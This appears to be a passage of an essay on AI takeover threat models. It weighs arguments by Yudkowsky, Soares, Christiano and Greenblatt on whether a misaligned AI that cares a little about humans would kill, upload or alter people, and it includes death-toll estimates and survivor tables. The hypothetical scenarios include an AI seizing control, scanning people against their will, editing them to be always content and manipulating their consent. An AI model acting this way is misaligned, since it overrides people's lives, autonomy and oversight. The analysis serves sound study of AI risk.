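Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that there are many ways to care a little about people, and that most of them would distort whatever the AI kept. An AI might grant every wish, so humanity would die the first time someone wished for its destruction. It might let people develop but steer them towards its own strange preferences. It might digitise everyone's brain and leave the copies to themselves in a simulated world, where whoever first mastered the controls would become dictator until the stars died out. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, because they don't expect an AI to care about people even this much.

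Christiano's best answer is that the AI can ask people whether they want it to scan them. People who edit nature can't find out whether a gazelle would give up its instincts for a life without lions. The AI wouldn't need a theory of people's deepest values to understand a refusal. If it was unsure how to help without doing harm, it could do very little and leave them where they were.

Soares's best answer is that people can agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Suppose the AI asks the emulations of Mara's village each month whether they would like it to remove one more worry. They always say yes, and the AI records their consent. After a hundred months, they are all as incapable of grief as the always-content emulation.

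Christiano's answer therefore seems stronger on whether an AI with this kind of concern would scan people against their will, while Soares's seems stronger on what might happen to the copies afterwards. The argument led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would warp existing people instead of killing them. It also partly persuaded him that leaving out the possibility of stored brains could mislead people. Christiano accepted that an AI would stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability.

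Christiano and Soares still disagree about how likely an AI is to care about people's actual wishes. Human beings are the only clear example of minds that came to care about weaker creatures, and the two writers draw different lessons from that example. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested that an AI might care about an ideal human instead of existing people. It might then replace people with beings it considered closer to that ideal.

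If an AI has only a weak wish for humans to exist, even a poor copy might satisfy it. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet. If the AI's wish worked like that, village figures could satisfy it, much as smiley faces would have satisfied Hibbard's machine in Yudkowsky's objection. Another reader thought that if some human-related goal survived in such an AI, it would usually lead to crude simulated people who praised the AI's work around the clock.

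### When uploading counts as death

To estimate how many people would die in a takeover, Greenblatt had to decide whether uploaded people count as dead. In his notes, he counts an upload as a death unless the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection. It is still a death if they would object only because of what happens to them after the scan. He also counts any change made without a person's informed consent that they would consider about as bad as dying or that makes them an extremely different person, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it.

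Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes everyone to be dead, by this definition, within 300 years. Humanity would not be extinct if only willing uploads remained, with no human bodies, but it would be if the AI killed everyone and later simulated new people unconnected to anyone now alive.

He guesses that extinction is about 25% likely if misaligned AIs take over. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore

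0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One reader who found the general reasoning sensible put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make the expected death toll much higher.

Greenblatt's estimates also depend on his definition of death. Suppose that, averaged over all takeover scenarios, 10% of people end up as uploads they would accept, and another 5% as faithful uploads they would have refused. Someone who thinks a person dies with their body would add the 10%, raising the share of people who die from 50% to 60%. Someone who thinks a faithful upload is always the same person would subtract the 5%, lowering it to 45%. Both could agree with Greenblatt about what the AI would do. He thinks that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would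 change his numbers little, presumably because he expects an AI that preserved people to keep most of them in their bodies.

Greenblatt's definition combines two separate questions, whether someone survives and whether they consent. Suppose Ilse believes her soul will go to heaven when her body dies, and she doesn't want to be scanned. The AI scans her anyway, and the emulation wakes up horrified. By his definition, Ilse is dead. But if the emulation is Ilse, she is alive in a condition she thinks is worse than death.

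Greenblatt wants to count outcomes that are as bad as death for the people concerned, and a forced upload is one of them whether or not Ilse survives it. His definition works for a forecast, but it is less useful for judging whether the AI has preserved anyone.

### Counting the survivors

Suppose the AI uploads all 8 billion people and destroys their bodies. It explains the scan to 1 billion of them, who agree, and asks nobody else. Of the other 7 billion, 3 billion would have accepted on reflection and 3 billion would have refused. The last billion would have accepted a faithful upload, but the AI edits them to be always content, which they would have refused. Assume that all the emulations are conscious, that the unedited ones are faithful, and that the AI runs one copy of each person.

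| Group | Survivors if a person needs the same body | Survivors on the wide psychological view | Survivors by Greenblatt's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion who agreed | 0 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 3 billion who would accept on reflection | 0 | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| 3 billion who would refuse on reflection | 0 | 3 billion | 0 |
| 1 billion whom the AI edited | 0 | Disputed | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 7 to 8 billion | 4 billion |

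The shares are invented, but they show how widely the answers can differ. Even if the AI truthfully described every scan it had made, people would still disagree about whether it had killed everybody or almost nobody. If the emulations were not conscious, the last two columns would also be hard to defend.

The 3 billion who would have accepted on reflection are the least certain part of Greenblatt's count, because nobody has asked them. The AI has to predict what each of them would conclude, and it has an interest in the answer. One commenter thought it would be fairly reasonable for an AI to tell people that it knew better than they did what they would want after a month's thought. It might be right, but some people may have no settled answer to predict, since philosophers have thought about uploading for much longer than a month and still disagree. What people conclude might depend on whether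 they hear about gradual replacement before or after the harmless scanner, and the AI could choose the order. If only people who actually agreed count as survivors, the total falls from 4 billion to 1 billion.

Even actual agreement can carry little weight if the AI has restricted people's choices. The same discussion includes an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between dying, living in a basic shelter, and becoming uploads with a standard of living a thousand times higher. The commenter who described it expected most people to choose uploading on reflection, but called their consent ambiguous at best. Their consent seems weaker still if the AI had first made the Earth uninhabitable. A fair offer would include a decent life in one's own body, which Greenblatt estimates even a slightly caring AI could usually provide. Greenblatt thinks it would be natural for such an AI not to upload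 people who regard uploading as death, unless it had no better option.

### People, the species and human culture

The AI announced that it had preserved "humanity", which can mean every living person, the human species, or the culture people have built up and handed on.

The human species could survive even if most people died. If the AI kept 10,000 people in a comfortable habitat and let everyone else die, the survivors and their descendants could keep the species going for as long as the AI looked after them. About 800,000 people would have died for each one it kept. Conservationists reasonably celebrate when a rare frog breeds in captivity, even though all the frogs they originally caught are dead, because their goal was to save the species. But people mostly want themselves and their children to survive. An AI that learned about preservation from conservation projects might not see the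 difference, or might see it and not care. It could also kill everyone and grow new humans from stored genomes, which would bring back the species but none of the people it killed.

People could also survive without the species. If everyone freely chose to become an upload, and the wide psychological view is true, the AI would have preserved every person, but *Homo sapiens* would have died out. Whether that would be a loss depends on what was good about the species existing. A couple who wanted a baby might feel the loss strongly, unless uploads could also have children.

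Culture can partly outlast both, because much of it is recorded. People still read Sumerian poems about four thousand years after the last families stopped speaking Sumerian at home. But those poems still have human readers, whereas if the AI kept every recording of every lullaby and no people, there would be nobody to sing them to a child.

Suppose the AI made one kind of copy for everybody:

| What the AI keeps | Each person | The species | Human culture |
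|---|---|---|---|
| A: labelled icons | No | No | A list of names |
| B: scripted figures | No | No | Some faces, clothes and gestures, as in a museum display |
| C: chatbots | No, though they might carry on some people's projects | No | A great deal, but only as records that can answer questions |
| D: emulations | Yes on the wide psychological view, no on the bodily views | Not as an animal species | Yes, if they are conscious and can live together |
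| E: always-content emulations | Doubtful even on the wide psychological view | Not as an animal species | Only part of it |

The chatbots do best at preserving culture. Together, eight billion of them would contain nearly every language, joke and recipe. But they might not add much to what the AI already had. If it was trained on human writing, as today's language models are, it would carry a lot of human culture without keeping a copy of anybody.

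The emulations could continue a culture as well as record it, by arguing, marrying and inventing new kinds of music, but only if the AI let them. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, the AI separates people so that they can't kill each other. On the psychological view, every person might then survive, but they couldn't sing in choirs or play football. In a different example, the AI governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, no matter how much they come to dislike those values. This would preserve the culture of one decade but stop new ones from developing.

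The always-content emulations would have a stranger culture. They could recite every lament ever written but would have no reason to write another. They also wouldn't protest against the AI, and it might present the lack of protest as evidence that it governs well.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that confining humanity to a terrarium while an AI took the rest of the universe would be a tragedy even if everyone inside were happy. Greenblatt also expects the future to be much less good if misaligned AIs take over, whether or not they kill anyone. That loss doesn't depend on whether an upload is the same person. If the AI left every villager in their own body and house, it would have preserved them by every definition in the first table, but they would still have no say in what it did with everything else.
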